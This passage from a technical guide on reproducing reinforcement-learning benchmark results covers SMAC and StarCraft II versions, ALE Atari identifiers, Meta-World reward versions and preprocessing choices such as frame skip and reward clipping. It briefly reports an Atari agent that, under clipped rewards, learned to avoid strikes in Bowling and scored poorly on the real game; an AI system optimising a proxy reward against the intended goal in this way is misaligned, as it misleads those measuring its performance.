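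The usual reply is that researchers may change the environment freely, provided that they rename the result. The SMAC maintainers take this view in practice. They explain how to design and add new maps on the software's page, WhiRL's *SMAC*. Three of the original authors also co-wrote the SMACv2 paper, which breaks most of the prohibitions in Appendix B. SMACv2 randomises the teams and starting positions, and replaces the uniform sight and shooting ranges with values from the real game, subject to a minimum shooting range of two. Because SMACv2 has its own name, these changes do not affect older SMAC scores.

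Giving an altered benchmark a new name also allows experiments on what agents can see. In their harder variant, Ellis and colleagues varied the chance that an agent could see an enemy that a teammate had spotted first. Teams came close to solving some of the battles when everyone could see every enemy in range, and struggled when only the agent that first spotted an enemy could see it. Both results come from the same altered game, so they can be compared with each other, though not with SMAC scores.

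The reply deals better with the complaint about blocked research than with the one about overfitting. A successor helps only if researchers move to it and use the names consistently, and many still report SMAC results because earlier papers did. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) presents its main results as SMAC results, on maps with SMAC names such as 8m and MMM2, and explains in a sentence at the start of the results that these labels refer to the SMACv2 versions. A reader who missed that sentence might compare the paper's win rate on 8m with the 97.7% that Yu and colleagues report for QMIX on the original map, even though the two battles are different.

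## Fixing the software version

The label 8m can refer to two different battles, depending on which software runs it, and the name "Breakout" is also ambiguous. According to ALE's announcement of version 0.7, the game's North American cartridge used the NTSC colour standard, while builds for other regions used PAL or SECAM. The builds play alike but can look very different, which matters to an agent that learns from the screen. ALE also offers 12 modes and two difficulty levels for Breakout, which makes 24 variants even with the same frame skip and action set.

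To repeat a test, another researcher needs the version of every package, the environment's identifier, the build of the game, the wrapper library and every argument that differs from its default. Changing just one of these can change the score.

### A new number for every change

OpenAI's Gym tried to include some of this information in each environment's name. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) reasoned that if an environment changes, "results before and after the change would be incomparable", and they guaranteed that any change would come with a higher version number. Their example was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A change in how Cartpole-v0 worked would make it Cartpole-v1. Scores with the same identifier would then always come from the same task.

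Gymnasium, Gym's successor, has a weaker form of the rule. Towers and colleagues call it a convention that a change in behaviour "should" raise the version number. The maintainers followed it in April 2026, when Gymnasium 1.3.0 moved Taxi, a small grid game, to v4 because its rain option had not worked as documented.

A version number shows only that something changed, so a reader still has to look up what. It also doesn't help if maintainers change an environment without updating the number. Both problems arose with the Atari games.

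### Decoding v0, v4 and v5

Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists the settings behind each Atari identifier. For Breakout they are:

| Identifier | Frame skip | Sticky-action probability | Action set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout-v0 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 0.25 | Minimal (4) |
| BreakoutDeterministic-v0 | 4 | 0.25 | Minimal (4) |
| BreakoutNoFrameskip-v0 | 1 | 0.25 | Minimal (4) |
| Breakout-v4 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 0 | Minimal (4) |
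| BreakoutDeterministic-v4 | 4 | 0 | Minimal (4) |
| BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0 | Minimal (4) |
| ALE/Breakout-v5 (current) | 4 | 0.25 | Minimal (4) |

In these settings, v4 differs from v0 only in that it switches sticky actions off, although the names suggest an early release and a later one. A researcher who moved from v0 to v4 to keep up to date would have removed the randomness from the controls, and a later move to v5 would have brought it back. The Farama Foundation warns that sticky actions can lower an agent's performance, so anyone comparing two learning curves should check this setting first.

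The variant in an environment's name, such as Deterministic or NoFrameskip, matters as much as the version number because it sets the frame skip. Breakout-v4 uses a random skip of 2, 3 or 4, so an agent makes about 20 decisions a second, against 15 in BreakoutDeterministic-v4, which uses a fixed skip of four. Ten million decisions come to about 30 million frames in Breakout-v4, 40 million in BreakoutDeterministic-v4 and 10 million in BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4. NoFrameskip suits researchers whose wrapper does the skipping. If they switch to v5, they have to turn off the environment's own frame skip.

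ALE 0.11, released in April 2025, cut the registered Atari identifiers from 960 to 210, keeping only the NoFrameskip-v4 and v5 forms. To reproduce an old score on Breakout-v0, a researcher now has to look up its settings on the Farama Foundation's page and pass them in by hand.

### How v5 changed meaning

ALE 0.7.0 introduced the v5 environments in September 2021, with the frame skip of five and the 18 actions that Machado and colleagues had used. On 17 February 2022, release 0.7.4 switched these environments to a frame skip of four and the minimal action set but kept the v5 identifiers. Under Gym's 2016 versioning rule, the changed environments should have been labelled v6.

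In Breakout, an agent using the defaults went from choosing among 18 actions 12 times a second to choosing among 4 actions 15 times a second. A run of 10 million decisions now took 40 million frames instead of 50 million. The change was defensible, since v5 was only five months old and the new settings matched those of most published work. But a score reported on "ALE/Breakout-v5" in a paper from early 2022 could come from either environment, and readers can tell which only from the version of ale-py, the package that contains ALE.

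The documentation was also out of date. Farama Foundation's *Atari* page for Gymnasium 0.26.3, which came out after the change, still lists a frame skip of five and the full action set for v5. A methods section based on that page would have reported settings that the software no longer used. The same page lists a sticky-action probability of 0 for the Deterministic-v0 games, while the current page lists 0.25. Researchers should therefore use the documentation to identify which settings to check, then check their values in the running environment.

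### The same number in other libraries

Some libraries reuse the names with other settings. EnvPool, which runs many copies of a game at once to speed up training, has its own Breakout-v5. According to EnvPool's *Atari* page, its settings follow NoFrameskip-v4 with a standard set of wrappers, so sticky actions are off by default. The official name, ALE/Breakout-v5, differs only in its prefix, which authors often drop when they write up their results.

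ALE's tool for running many games at once also differs from v5. According to Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*, the class that programmers call directly has sticky actions off and reward clipping on by default. If a program adds up the clipped rewards, a Breakout agent that scores 24 by breaking ten blue bricks and two red ones will be reported at 12, because each brick counts as 1. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes another wrapper around the Atari games that also has sticky actions off by default.

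Sticky actions hurt agents that replay memorized action sequences far more than they hurt DQN, so two teams' "Breakout-v5" scores could be nearly equal for one method and far apart for another.

### Bug fixes that leave the identifier alone

An identifier also does not change when maintainers repair the emulator or the code that reads the game's score. Farama Foundation's release notes list many such repairs. The ones most likely to affect a comparison are these:

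| ALE release | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5.0 | June 2015 | Colour averaging off by default |
| 0.5.1 | October 2015 | Colour averaging on again |
| 0.6.0 | December 2017 | Colour averaging off again; fixes to the end of the game in Q*bert and the minimal action set in Pong |
| 0.6.1 | November 2019 | Fix to how ALE detects lives in Gravitar |
| 0.7.0 | September 2021 | Fix to the random number generator, which made ALE fully deterministic |
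| 0.7.4 | February 2022 | Fix to the end-of-game signal in Chopper Command; new v5 defaults |
| 0.10.2 | February 2025 | Fix to paddle strength for programs that call ALE directly |
| 0.11.1 | May 2025 | Fixes to frame skipping and lost lives when many games run at once |
| 0.12.0 | May 2026 | Fix to continuous actions |

The Q*bert fix can change scores because, if the software detects the end of an episode at the wrong moment, the score covers too little play or too much. In Pong, the minimal action set determines which moves the agent can make and how many it has to try. The release notes do not report how much either fix changes scores, so nobody can correct an older score by a known amount.

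ALE changed its default for colour averaging three times in thirty months. Many Atari games draw some objects only on every other frame, so an agent that looks at single frames may miss them. Colour averaging blends successive frames to keep these objects visible. A 2015 paper and a 2018 paper that both used ALE's defaults may therefore have given their agents different images of the same game.

Before version 0.7.0, about 20% of the supported games also contained a hidden source of randomness, according to the version 0.7 announcement. These games seeded their random numbers from the state of the console, which ALE did not fully control, so two runs with the same seed and the same button presses could produce different results.

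Researchers do not always receive a fix as soon as it is made. Towers and colleagues point out that Gym used its own copy of ALE, which lacked such fixes, until 2021. A 2019 paper that used Gym may therefore have run Q*bert without the 2017 fix.

The latest of these repairs concerns continuous actions. *CALE* (2024) extended ALE so that an agent can push the joystick by any amount in any direction, and the software converts the push into one of the ordinary moves. ALE has offered this option since September 2024, but until version 0.12.0, in May 2026, it got some conversions wrong. For example, an agent that pushed down and left received a different move. Continuous-action scores from those 20 months were therefore produced with the faulty conversion. Agents that use the ordinary list of actions were not affected.

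Breakout also had a bug in the same period. In ALE versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, paddle strength defaulted to zero instead of full strength when a program called ALE directly without specifying it. Gymnasium set the strength itself, so its users were unaffected. Two researchers using the same ALE release could therefore have had different paddle behavior, depending on whether they called ALE directly or through Gymnasium.

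### Meta-World, where a new reward replaced the old one

Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a door or picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. Researchers use it to test whether one agent can learn many tasks at once. The standard sets are MT10, with ten tasks, and MT50, with all fifty. Researchers report the success rate averaged over the tasks.

McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, traced years of inconsistent results to the reward functions, which give the robot arm points at every step for getting closer to success. The first set, V1, adapted a single reward written for picking and placing, which runs from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step in that task. A second set, V2, later overwrote V1 and kept rewards between 0 and 10 in every task. The maintainers did not mark the change clearly, so some papers used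 V1 and others V2, but all reported success rates under the same benchmark names, "MT10" and "MT50".

The reward affects what the agent learns, but it does not directly affect the success rate, which depends only on whether the arm completes the task. Most of these agents train a single network to predict future reward for every task. If one task's rewards are a hundred times as large as another's, prediction errors on the first task dominate the training. V2 keeps rewards on a similar scale across tasks, and McLean and colleagues found that an agent's prediction error was much lower with it.

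To measure the effect, they rebuilt several published methods in one code base, took each method's settings from its original paper and trained it with both reward functions. They ran every experiment with 10 seeds and tested each trained agent for 50 episodes per task, one for each goal position, for a total of 500 episodes on MT10 and 2,500 on MT50. They summarised the results with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest, so one failed or lucky run has little influence.

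Their main comparison covers three methods. Soft Modularization learns how to route information between shared parts of a network. PaCo combines a shared set of parameters with a set for each task. MOORE, the most recent, keeps several shared representations and forces them to differ from one another. The published scores come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE.

| Task set and reward | Soft Modularization | PaCo | MOORE |
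|---|---|---|---|
| MT10, published | 71.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| MT10, V1 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| MT10, V2 | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| MT50, published | 61.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| MT50, V1 | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| MT50, V2 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

In the published results on the ten-task set, MOORE ranks first, PaCo second and Soft Modularization third, 16.9 points behind MOORE. When every method uses the V1 reward function, Soft Modularization ranks first, MOORE second and PaCo third. The order is the same with V2, but Soft Modularization leads MOORE by only 1.7 points, which is close to a tie.

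The published table compared MOORE trained with the V2 reward function to Soft Modularization trained with V1. Soft Modularization's published score of 71.8 nearly matches the 71.4 that McLean and colleagues measured with V1. Switching to V2 raised its score by 13.5 points, so the reward function accounts for most of MOORE's apparent lead. Another 5.5 points come from the difference between MOORE's published score and the 83.2 that McLean and colleagues measured for it with V2.

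The evidence is weaker on the fifty-task set because MOORE has two different scores with the V2 reward. The main comparison lists 65.3, half a point behind Soft Modularization, but an appendix to *Meta-World+* lists 72.0, which would put MOORE 6.2 points ahead. The appendix also lists PaCo's published MT10 score as 71.6, while the main comparison lists 85.4. If 71.6 is right, PaCo had no published lead over Soft Modularization. Neither discrepancy affects the MT10 comparison between Soft Modularization and MOORE.

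Losing a software version can also make a result impossible to check. The published scores for PCGrad, which adjusts training when two tasks pull the network in opposite directions, were 90 on MT10 and 70 on MT50. McLean and colleagues got 70.5 and 45.8 with V1, close to the scores an earlier group had obtained. They think the original experiments probably used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available.

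McLean and colleagues also tested two methods that learn to adapt quickly to new tasks. MAML did about equally well with either reward, but RL² did much worse with V1, probably because it receives the raw rewards as part of its input.

McLean and colleagues' new release lets users choose the V1 or V2 reward function, so researchers can reproduce both sets of old results. Its task names end in v3 (such as reach-v3) whichever reward is used, so a paper still has to report the reward separately. They also conclude that researchers should run their own baselines. One MT10 experiment took them about six hours on an A100 graphics card, so most groups could have retrained Soft Modularization with V2.

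### StarCraft II 4.6 and 4.10

SMAC's maintainers control their own code, but the battles run on StarCraft II, a commercial game that Blizzard updates. WhiRL warns on the software's page that performance "is not always comparable between versions" of the game. The results in the SMAC paper come from build 4.6.2.69232, not from 4.10. The maintainers published the data from their original runs, but they tell anyone using the current version not to compare results with those data because the game has changed.

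A researcher can use the wrong version by accident. On a Mac or Windows computer with the default installation, the software that connects SMAC to the game uses the latest installed copy, so an automatic update can change the environment between two experiments.

Several researchers treat the newer version as easier. *Consensus Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used 4.6 "rather than the easier version 4.10" and ran its baselines on the same version. If 4.10 is easier, a method tested on it can beat copied scores that were obtained on 4.6 without being any better.

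*Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) also used 4.6, because SMAC's makers had sorted the maps into difficulty levels on that version, and it predicted that the ranking of methods would not change much on 4.10. *RiskQ* (2023) ran its experiments on 4.6 and then repeated one scenario, MMM2, on 4.10, where its method still did well against three others. One scenario is weak evidence that rankings generally hold across versions, and Meta-World shows that a change to the environment can reorder methods.

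Using the same software version is not enough to make two scores comparable. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) collected published results for QMIX on four SMAC scenarios, all after 2 million training steps. The scores differed from paper to paper by more than the effect the 2022 paper attributes to the version. Other settings must account for the rest, and readers can identify them only if the papers report them.

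### Pinning and reporting a version

1. **Start from the baseline.** If the comparison depends on published scores, install the versions that produced them. If the paper does not give them, rerun the baseline.

2. **Install exact package versions.** A request for the latest version can give two members of the same team different environments. One package can also change another: the notes for Gym 0.26.0 on GitHub include a move to ale-py 0.8.0, so a researcher who upgraded only Gym could have changed the Atari software too. The latest ale-py is 0.12.1, which its package listing dates to 16 August 2026. PyPI's *ale py* page, on the main public index of Python packages, gives a checksum for each file, a long code that changes if the file does. Saving the checksum lets others confirm that they have the same one.

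3. **Fix the game build.** Since version 0.9.0, in May 2024, ale-py has included the game files, so its version number covers them unless a researcher loads files from another folder. For older work, record the checksum of each game file. For StarCraft II, give the full build number, as *AIR* does for both its SMAC and its SMACv2 experiments.

4. **Write out every argument, including those left at the default.** A team that had set the frame skip and the action set in its own code in 2021 would have kept the same values through release 0.7.4. A team that relied on the defaults would have changed its experiment by upgrading.

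5. **Check the running environment.** With all the wrappers in place, count the actions on offer (4 in Breakout with the minimal set, 18 with the full one) and see how many frames the game advances in one decision. This catches a double frame skip, a library with its own defaults and an out-of-date documentation page.

6. **Keep the same versions until the study ends.** If an upgrade is unavoidable, rerun everything that will appear in the same table, including the baselines.

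7. **Report the settings in the paper.** Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* asks researchers to state the level of randomness and the action set clearly. The rest takes only a few more words. A complete entry for one experiment might read: "ALE/Breakout-v5, ale-py 0.12.1, Gymnasium 1.3.0; mode 0, difficulty 0; sticky-action probability 0.25; minimal action set (4 actions); episodes capped at 108,000 frames; frame skip 1 in the game and 4 in Gymnasium's Atari preprocessing wrapper; scores from unclipped rewards."

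## Fixing what the agent sees and does

An Atari game outputs a colour image 60 times a second, any points scored and a signal when the game is over, and it takes joystick positions as input. Most agents play through wrappers that drop most of the images and shrink the rest, reduce the set of actions, clip the rewards and sometimes treat a lost life as the end of the game.

When comparing two agents, a workable rule for each of these changes is to ask whether the agent could have made it itself, given only the screen, the score, the game-over signal and the whole joystick. If so, the change is part of the agent, like the size of its neural network, and may differ between the two as long as the papers report the difference. If not, the change brings in outside knowledge, so it is part of the test and has to match.

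### Frame skip

Machado and colleagues note that the usual frame skip of four, which gives an agent 15 decisions a second, simplifies the learning problem and speeds up execution. If a shot takes 80 frames to reach its target, an agent that acts on every frame has to connect the hit with a choice it made 80 decisions earlier. With a skip of four, the choice was only 20 decisions earlier. But the agent cannot react to anything that happens during a skip until the skip ends.

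A longer skip also means that every setting counted in decisions covers more game time. Agents commonly see their last four images together, and a common discount is 0.99, which makes a reward 100 decisions away worth about 37% of an immediate one. The table shows how much game time the four images and the discount cover at different skips.

| Setup | Frames per decision | Decisions per second | Play covered by four images | Length of 100 decisions |
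|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoFrameskip-v4 with no wrapper | 1 | 60 | 0.07 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| ALE v5, or NoFrameskip-v4 with a skip-4 wrapper | 4 | 15 | 0.27 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| The original ALE experiments | 5 | 12 | 0.33 seconds | 8.3 seconds |
| ALE v5 with a skip-4 wrapper | 16 | 3.75 | 1.07 seconds | 26.7 seconds |

Frame skip belongs to the agent under the rule above, because an agent that may act on every frame can always choose to repeat an action. Machado and colleagues likewise call the time scale "an algorithmic choice" and therefore want researchers to count the skipped frames as training data. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge instead lists frame skip among the settings nobody may change. On Atari, a researcher who wants to compare learning methods should still give both agents the same skip, or a difference in score could come from the skip or the method.

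### Sixteen frames to a decision

A researcher can easily produce the last row of the table by accident. Putting a standard skip-4 wrapper around a v5 environment, which already has a skip of four, makes the agent act 3.75 times a second.

Pham and colleagues used this setup in a paper that first appeared in March 2026, and they disclose it in their October revision. Their method adds a bonus to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, for actions that were common in the agent's own best episodes. The agent made 10 million decisions over 160 million frames, while the published baselines made 50 million decisions over 200 million frames. The revision also corrects a graph whose horizontal axis was labeled as raw frames but showed decisions.

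The same paper gives some indication of how the long skip affects scores. Pham and colleagues ran ordinary PPO, without their bonus and with the small network from the DQN paper, on ten games. They report human-normalised scores, which convert back to points as follows.

| Game | PPO at 16 frames per decision, one run | PPO score quoted from earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 47 | 339 |
| Pong | −2.6 | 20.7 |
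| James Bond | about 7,500 | 511 |

In Breakout and Pong, the player has to keep correcting the paddle's position, and a quarter of a second between corrections is a long time. The James Bond score changed in the opposite direction, by a factor of about fifteen. The frame skip is only one possible cause of these differences, because these runs also had sticky actions, all 18 inputs and a fifth as many decisions, and there was only one run per game. Whatever the cause, the results in the left-hand column are not a replication of those in the right-hand column.

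Pham and colleagues base their claims of improvement on a different comparison, in which their method and the PPO baseline use the same network and the 16-frame setting. That comparison is fair on this point, but the result was close. The method's median score over the ten games was 4 percentage points above the baseline's with one seed, 43 below with another and 51 above with a third.

Most readers will not find the skip spelled out as clearly as it is in the revision. There are several ways to detect an undisclosed case:

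- **The environment's name.** "ALE/Breakout-v5" together with "standard preprocessing" or a skip-4 wrapper is a warning sign unless the paper also says that the built-in skip was off. NoFrameskip-v4 carries no such risk, because it has no built-in skip.
- **The ratio of frames to decisions.** If a paper gives both totals, dividing one by the other gives the skip. The answer should normally be 4.
- **The length of the longest episodes.** ALE stops a game after 108,000 frames by default. That is 27,000 decisions at a skip of four and 6,750 at a skip of 16, so a log in which long games all stop at 6,750 steps settles the matter.
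- **The released code.** The skip can appear in two places, the line that creates the environment and the line that wraps it, and a reader has to check both.
- **Odd baseline scores.** PPO usually finishes close to Pong's maximum of 21. A re-run baseline that ends near zero may have a long skip, though many other faults would look the same.

If none of these is available, the safest course is to write to the authors before using the score.

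### Merging the last two frames

Merging consecutive frames keeps objects visible when a game draws them only on every other frame. Machado and colleagues explain that the phosphors in 1970s televisions faded slowly enough to hide the gaps, but an emulator doesn't reproduce this fading.

The usual remedy for flicker, introduced with DQN, is to keep the brighter value of each pixel across the last two frames of each skip. ALE's older colour averaging blends the two frames instead. Keeping the brighter value preserves a flickering object at full brightness against a dark background, but it would erase a dark object that flickers against a bright one. Castro lists merging as the default in the Gymnasium, Dopamine and Stable-Baselines3 wrappers.

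ALE's own frame skip merges frames only if the researcher turns on colour averaging. A v5 environment without a wrapper passes on only the last of every four frames. If a game draws an object only on odd frames and the agent receives frames 4, 8, 12 and so on, the agent never sees that object. The skip of five in the early ALE work happens to avoid this problem, because frames 5, 10, 15 and 20 alternate between odd and even.

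The double skip brings the problem back even with a merging wrapper. The wrapper still combines the last two images it receives, but these are now frames 12 and 16 of the decision. Both are even, so an object drawn only on odd frames would be missing from the merged image.

Merging is part of the agent because it uses only the screen. Two agents can reasonably merge in different ways, but if only one merges, the other may face enemies it cannot see, and the gap between their scores would then be weak evidence of how well they learn.

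### Shrinking, greying and stacking

A full Atari image has 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers. The standard wrapper reduces it to an 84 by 84 greyscale image, or 7,056 numbers, about a fourteenth as many. This makes the agent's network smaller and faster. But the height shrinks by a factor of 2.5, so an object two pixels tall no longer fills a single row. Objects of different colours can also become the same shade of grey.

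All the libraries in Castro's survey shrink images to 84 by 84 pixels and turn them grey, so papers rarely differ in this setting, though they may differ in how they shrink the images. Toromanoff and colleagues normally used the OpenCV library, but one of their computers did not have it, so they used PIL for some runs, which produced slightly different images. They do not report any effect on scores, so readers cannot tell whether there was one. The choice of size and colour is part of the agent, because any agent could shrink its own images.

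Stacking is the last step in processing the observations. The wrapper keeps the four most recent processed images and gives the network all four together, 28,224 numbers in total. The stack shows which way the ball is moving and how fast, while a single image shows only where it is. With a skip of four and merging on, the four images come from frames 3 and 4, 7 and 8, 11 and 12, and 15 and 16 of the last 16 frames, so the network never receives the other eight.

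Stacking images gives an agent only information that an agent with a memory could have kept for itself, so it counts as part of the agent. The organisers of the Procgen contest reasoned similarly when they allowed wrappers that stack images. Comparing an agent that stacks four images with one that has its own memory, such as a recurrent network, is legitimate because it compares two ways to remember. A comparison between stacks of different lengths is harder to interpret, unless the researcher wants to study stack length.

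Castro tested how much frame skip and frame stacking matter by training DQN on the five Atari-5 games, with five seeds for each setting. Earlier researchers had chosen these games statistically because scores on them predict scores on the full suite. Castro reports that both settings had a "big impact" on performance. The paper presents the results as learning curves with 95% confidence intervals and gives no table, so readers cannot get the exact change in a particular game or convert a score from one frame skip to another. The tests also do not show whether these settings would change which of two agents scores higher, because DQN was the only agent.

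Castro also argues that a screen image is not a full state, and that ALE is better described as partially observable, because changing the frame stack and frame skip changes performance so much. In a true Markov decision process, the current state is all an agent needs, so older images should not help. The stacking result supports Castro's argument directly. The frame-skip result is weaker evidence, because repeating actions changes the decision process, and therefore the achievable score, even when the agent can see everything.

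### The action set

An Atari joystick has nine positions, including the centre, and a fire button, which makes 18 possible inputs. ALE's default list of inputs can be shorter. Castro gives the example of Phoenix, where the only valid moves are left, right, down and fire, so pushing the stick left, up-left or down-left has the same effect. ALE cuts the list for that game to 8.

A shorter list of inputs speeds up learning because the agent wastes fewer tries on inputs that do nothing. It makes no difference in a game that uses all 18 inputs, so the benefit varies by game, and an average over many games hides this.

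The short list breaks the rule at the start of this section. An agent with only the screen and the joystick would have to learn which inputs matter, while ALE looks them up in a table that people wrote for each game. The action set is therefore part of the test. Castro's comparison of action sets found a large effect on DQN's score, but it again used five seeds and reports the results only as curves.

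Toromanoff and colleagues add a practical argument for the full list, which is always the same 18 inputs. For some games, the short list has changed between versions of the standard Atari library, and they cite a case in which someone failed to reproduce a published Breakout score for this reason. A paper that uses the full list therefore has one less thing to report.

Neither list recreates the original controls in every game. People played Breakout and Pong with a paddle, a dial that sets the bat's position continuously, but ALE replaces the dial with left and right moves. Castro points out that this can make the games easier or harder than their designers intended. The change affects all agents equally, so it doesn't undermine comparisons between them, but it is a reason for caution when comparing agents with people who used the dial.

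### Reward clipping

The size of rewards varies widely between games. A point in Pong is worth 1, while an enemy in another game may be worth hundreds, and a learning algorithm that works well at one scale may be unstable at the other. Early ALE agents divided every reward by the first one they received in the game, assuming it was typical. DQN instead clips rewards to −1, 0 or 1, which lets the same settings work for all games, and most later agents copied this.

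Toromanoff and colleagues found that, with reward clipping, their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares in Bowling. A perfect game of ten strikes in a row brings a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1. Knocking the pins down one at a time brings many small rewards, each of which also counts as 1. The agent therefore did well on the clipped rewards but poorly on the game score reported in the results.

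Frame skip also affects reward clipping, because a wrapper normally adds up the points from all the frames in a decision before they are clipped. Suppose an agent earns 10 points three times within 16 frames. At a skip of four, it receives a total reward of 3 if the gains fall in different decisions. At a skip of 16, where one decision covers all 16 frames, it receives 1. Two laboratories that both clip rewards to −1, 0 or 1 can therefore train on different rewards if their frame skips differ.

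Reward clipping counts as part of the agent if it is used only in training, because any agent could ignore the size of its rewards. Reported scores must always use unclipped rewards. Pham and colleagues give the necessary detail in one sentence, stating that they clip rewards for learning and compute all reported scores from the raw points. An agent that learns from unclipped rewards and handles the different reward scales in another way can fairly be compared with one that clips, since both aim at the same final score.

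Raw scores also need checking for counter rollovers. Toromanoff and colleagues noticed that their agent's scores in Asterix rose to a million and then collapsed to apparently random values, even though the agent was playing almost perfectly. The game's counter rolls over at a million, and ALE records the rollover as a reward of minus one million. They found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender, and they suggest ignoring any single reward below −1,000, since none of the 61 games they tested has a genuine reward that low. Without this correction, a weaker agent that stops just short of the rollover can appear to beat a stronger one.

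### The lost-life signal

Wrappers that end a training episode at each lost life usually let the game continue with the next life, so only the learning algorithm treats the lost life as an end.

Ending the episode when the agent loses a life affects learning by changing the future score the agent expects. Suppose an agent playing Breakout expects 10 more points if it keeps the ball in play and 9 more if it misses, because a new ball will follow. Missing lowers its expected score by only 1 point, so the agent has little reason to avoid it. If the episode ends at the miss, the expected future score drops from 10 to zero, and the agent learns much faster that losing a life is bad.

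The life-loss signal does not always help, and Machado and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Bellemare and others that it can lower performance. This could happen, for example, in a game where losing a life is worthwhile, perhaps to collect a large bonus, because the agent would learn to avoid losing that life. Castro shows the large effect measured for DQN only as curves, so its exact size in any one game cannot be read off.

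The life-loss signal is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium but on in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, so readers cannot tell from a phrase such as "default preprocessing" whether it was on unless the paper names the library.

The libraries with the signal on also press fire for the agent at every reset. These two defaults depend on each other. Farama Foundation lists eight games that stay frozen until the player presses something:

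| Game | Input that starts it | Needed again after each lost life |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | Any movement | Yes |
| Bowling | Fire | Yes |
| Breakout | Fire | Yes |
| Donkey Kong | Fire | No |
| Human Cannonball | Fire | Yes |
| Space War | Fire or up | Yes |
| Tennis | Fire | Yes |
| Trondead | Any input | No |

When a lost life counts as the end of an episode, the wrapper presses fire after every life, so the agent never has to. If a researcher follows the 2017 advice and turns off the life signal without changing anything else, the wrapper launches only the first ball in Breakout, and the agent has to launch the other four.

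Toromanoff and colleagues saw agents get stuck at this point for long periods, filling the store of past experience they learn from with images of a motionless screen. They suspect that the full action set makes this worse because there are more inputs to try. In Breakout, however, an agent that finds the fire button by chance should find it sooner with the full set, because nine of the 18 inputs include fire and all nine serve the ball, compared with one of the four on the short list. A stuck agent that picks a random input on 1% of its decisions would wait an average of 200 decisions, or 13 seconds of play, with the full set and 400 decisions with the short one. But an agent that learns the value of each input separately has more to learn with 18 inputs, so the full set may still make learning harder.

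The life signal can also distort the reported score. Machado and colleagues and Toromanoff and colleagues both take scores from training episodes. With the signal on, a training episode is one life, so a Breakout agent that scores 100 in a whole game would average about 20 per episode. To avoid this, the code has to record points underneath the wrapper, where an episode is still a whole game.

By the rule above, the life-loss signal is part of the test. It marks losing a life as important before the agent has any experience of it, and neither the score nor the game-over signal shows when a life is lost. Both sides of a comparison have to use the same setting for the signal in training.

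### How much should the agent be told?

Researchers still disagree about two settings, the action set and the life signal. Machado and colleagues, and later Toromanoff and colleagues in SABER, gave agents all 18 inputs and no life signal, because ALE exists to test general ability. An agent facing an unfamiliar task will not be told which inputs matter or which events to avoid.

Common practice is to use the short list, and two of the four libraries in Castro's survey use the life signal. The best argument for the short list is comparability, since most scores since DQN come from agents that used it. ALE's maintainers gave the same reason for making it the default again. One can also doubt that the full set measures anything interesting. A person can learn the controls from the manual in a minute, and an agent shows little intelligence by spending part of its training discovering that pushing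 the stick up does nothing in Breakout.

Toromanoff and colleagues measured how much the stricter rules lowered the scores of Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN. They used a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record, with 30-minute episodes and 200 million frames of training. Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.20% across the games. When they retrained it with sticky actions, all 18 inputs and no life signal, the median was 2.61% and the mean fell from 24.1% to 17.1%. The 1.59-point drop in the median was nearly as large as Rainbow's 1.8-point lead over DQN when both followed the same rules. A table that mixed the two sets of rules could therefore hide most of Rainbow's improvement over DQN or make it look nearly twice as large.

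The experiment does not show which rule lowered the scores, because three settings changed together and the code was a new implementation. It also does not show that the rules favour one method over another. Rainbow remained ahead of DQN under the stricter rules, which suggests that large differences between methods persist under them, though small ones might not.

The choice should depend on the claim. A researcher who claims that one learning method is better than another can use either convention, provided that both methods were trained under it, and the short list makes the result easier to check against older work. A researcher who claims that an agent can master games it knows nothing about should use the full set and no life signal, because the short list and the life signal both give the agent information about the game. If the budget allows, training both methods under both conventions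 on a handful of games would show whether their ranking changes. Neither Castro's experiments with a single agent nor the Rainbow re-run can show this.

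## Keeping agents from memorising the game

Two agents with the same frame skip, action set and treatment of lost lives can still learn very different things. Because Atari games are deterministic, an agent can score well with an open-loop policy, which repeats one fixed sequence of actions whatever appears on the screen. Readers usually take a high score as evidence of a closed-loop policy, which chooses each action in response to what the agent sees.

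### Why the same inputs give the same game

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes how programmers worked around this. Many games computed each random-looking number from the previous one by a fixed rule, always beginning with the same number. They did this once per frame, even on the title screen, so the number at the start of play depended on the player's unpredictable timing. Other games used the player's moves as the source of randomness. A program that starts on the same frame and sends the same inputs removes both kinds of variation.

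ALE also contains code that is meant to make every episode begin in the same state, but it has not always worked. *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021) used two search methods to measure how many different situations an agent can reach from each position. In a deterministic game the two methods must give identical results, but they did so in only 93 of 103 games, even after a patch that fixed most of the known faults. The paper quotes Bellemare, one of ALE's creators, as saying that its determinism "has always been brittle at best".

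If an environment always starts in the same state and always responds to an action in the same way, some fixed sequence of actions will do as well as any policy can, a result Ellis and colleagues state for teams of agents. We therefore cannot use a score in such an environment to show that an agent needs to look at the screen.

### The Brute

Machado and colleagues used an agent called the Brute to show how much memorising can achieve. The Brute learns no general rule about a game. It stores every game it has played in a tree. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node is a history, meaning all the actions and images up to that point. It then repeats four steps:

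1. Starting at the root, it takes the action with the highest known value at every node, so it replays its best game so far.
2. At each node, there is a small chance that it takes a random action instead. This usually leads to a history it has never seen, where every action is equally unknown, so it plays at random until the game ends.
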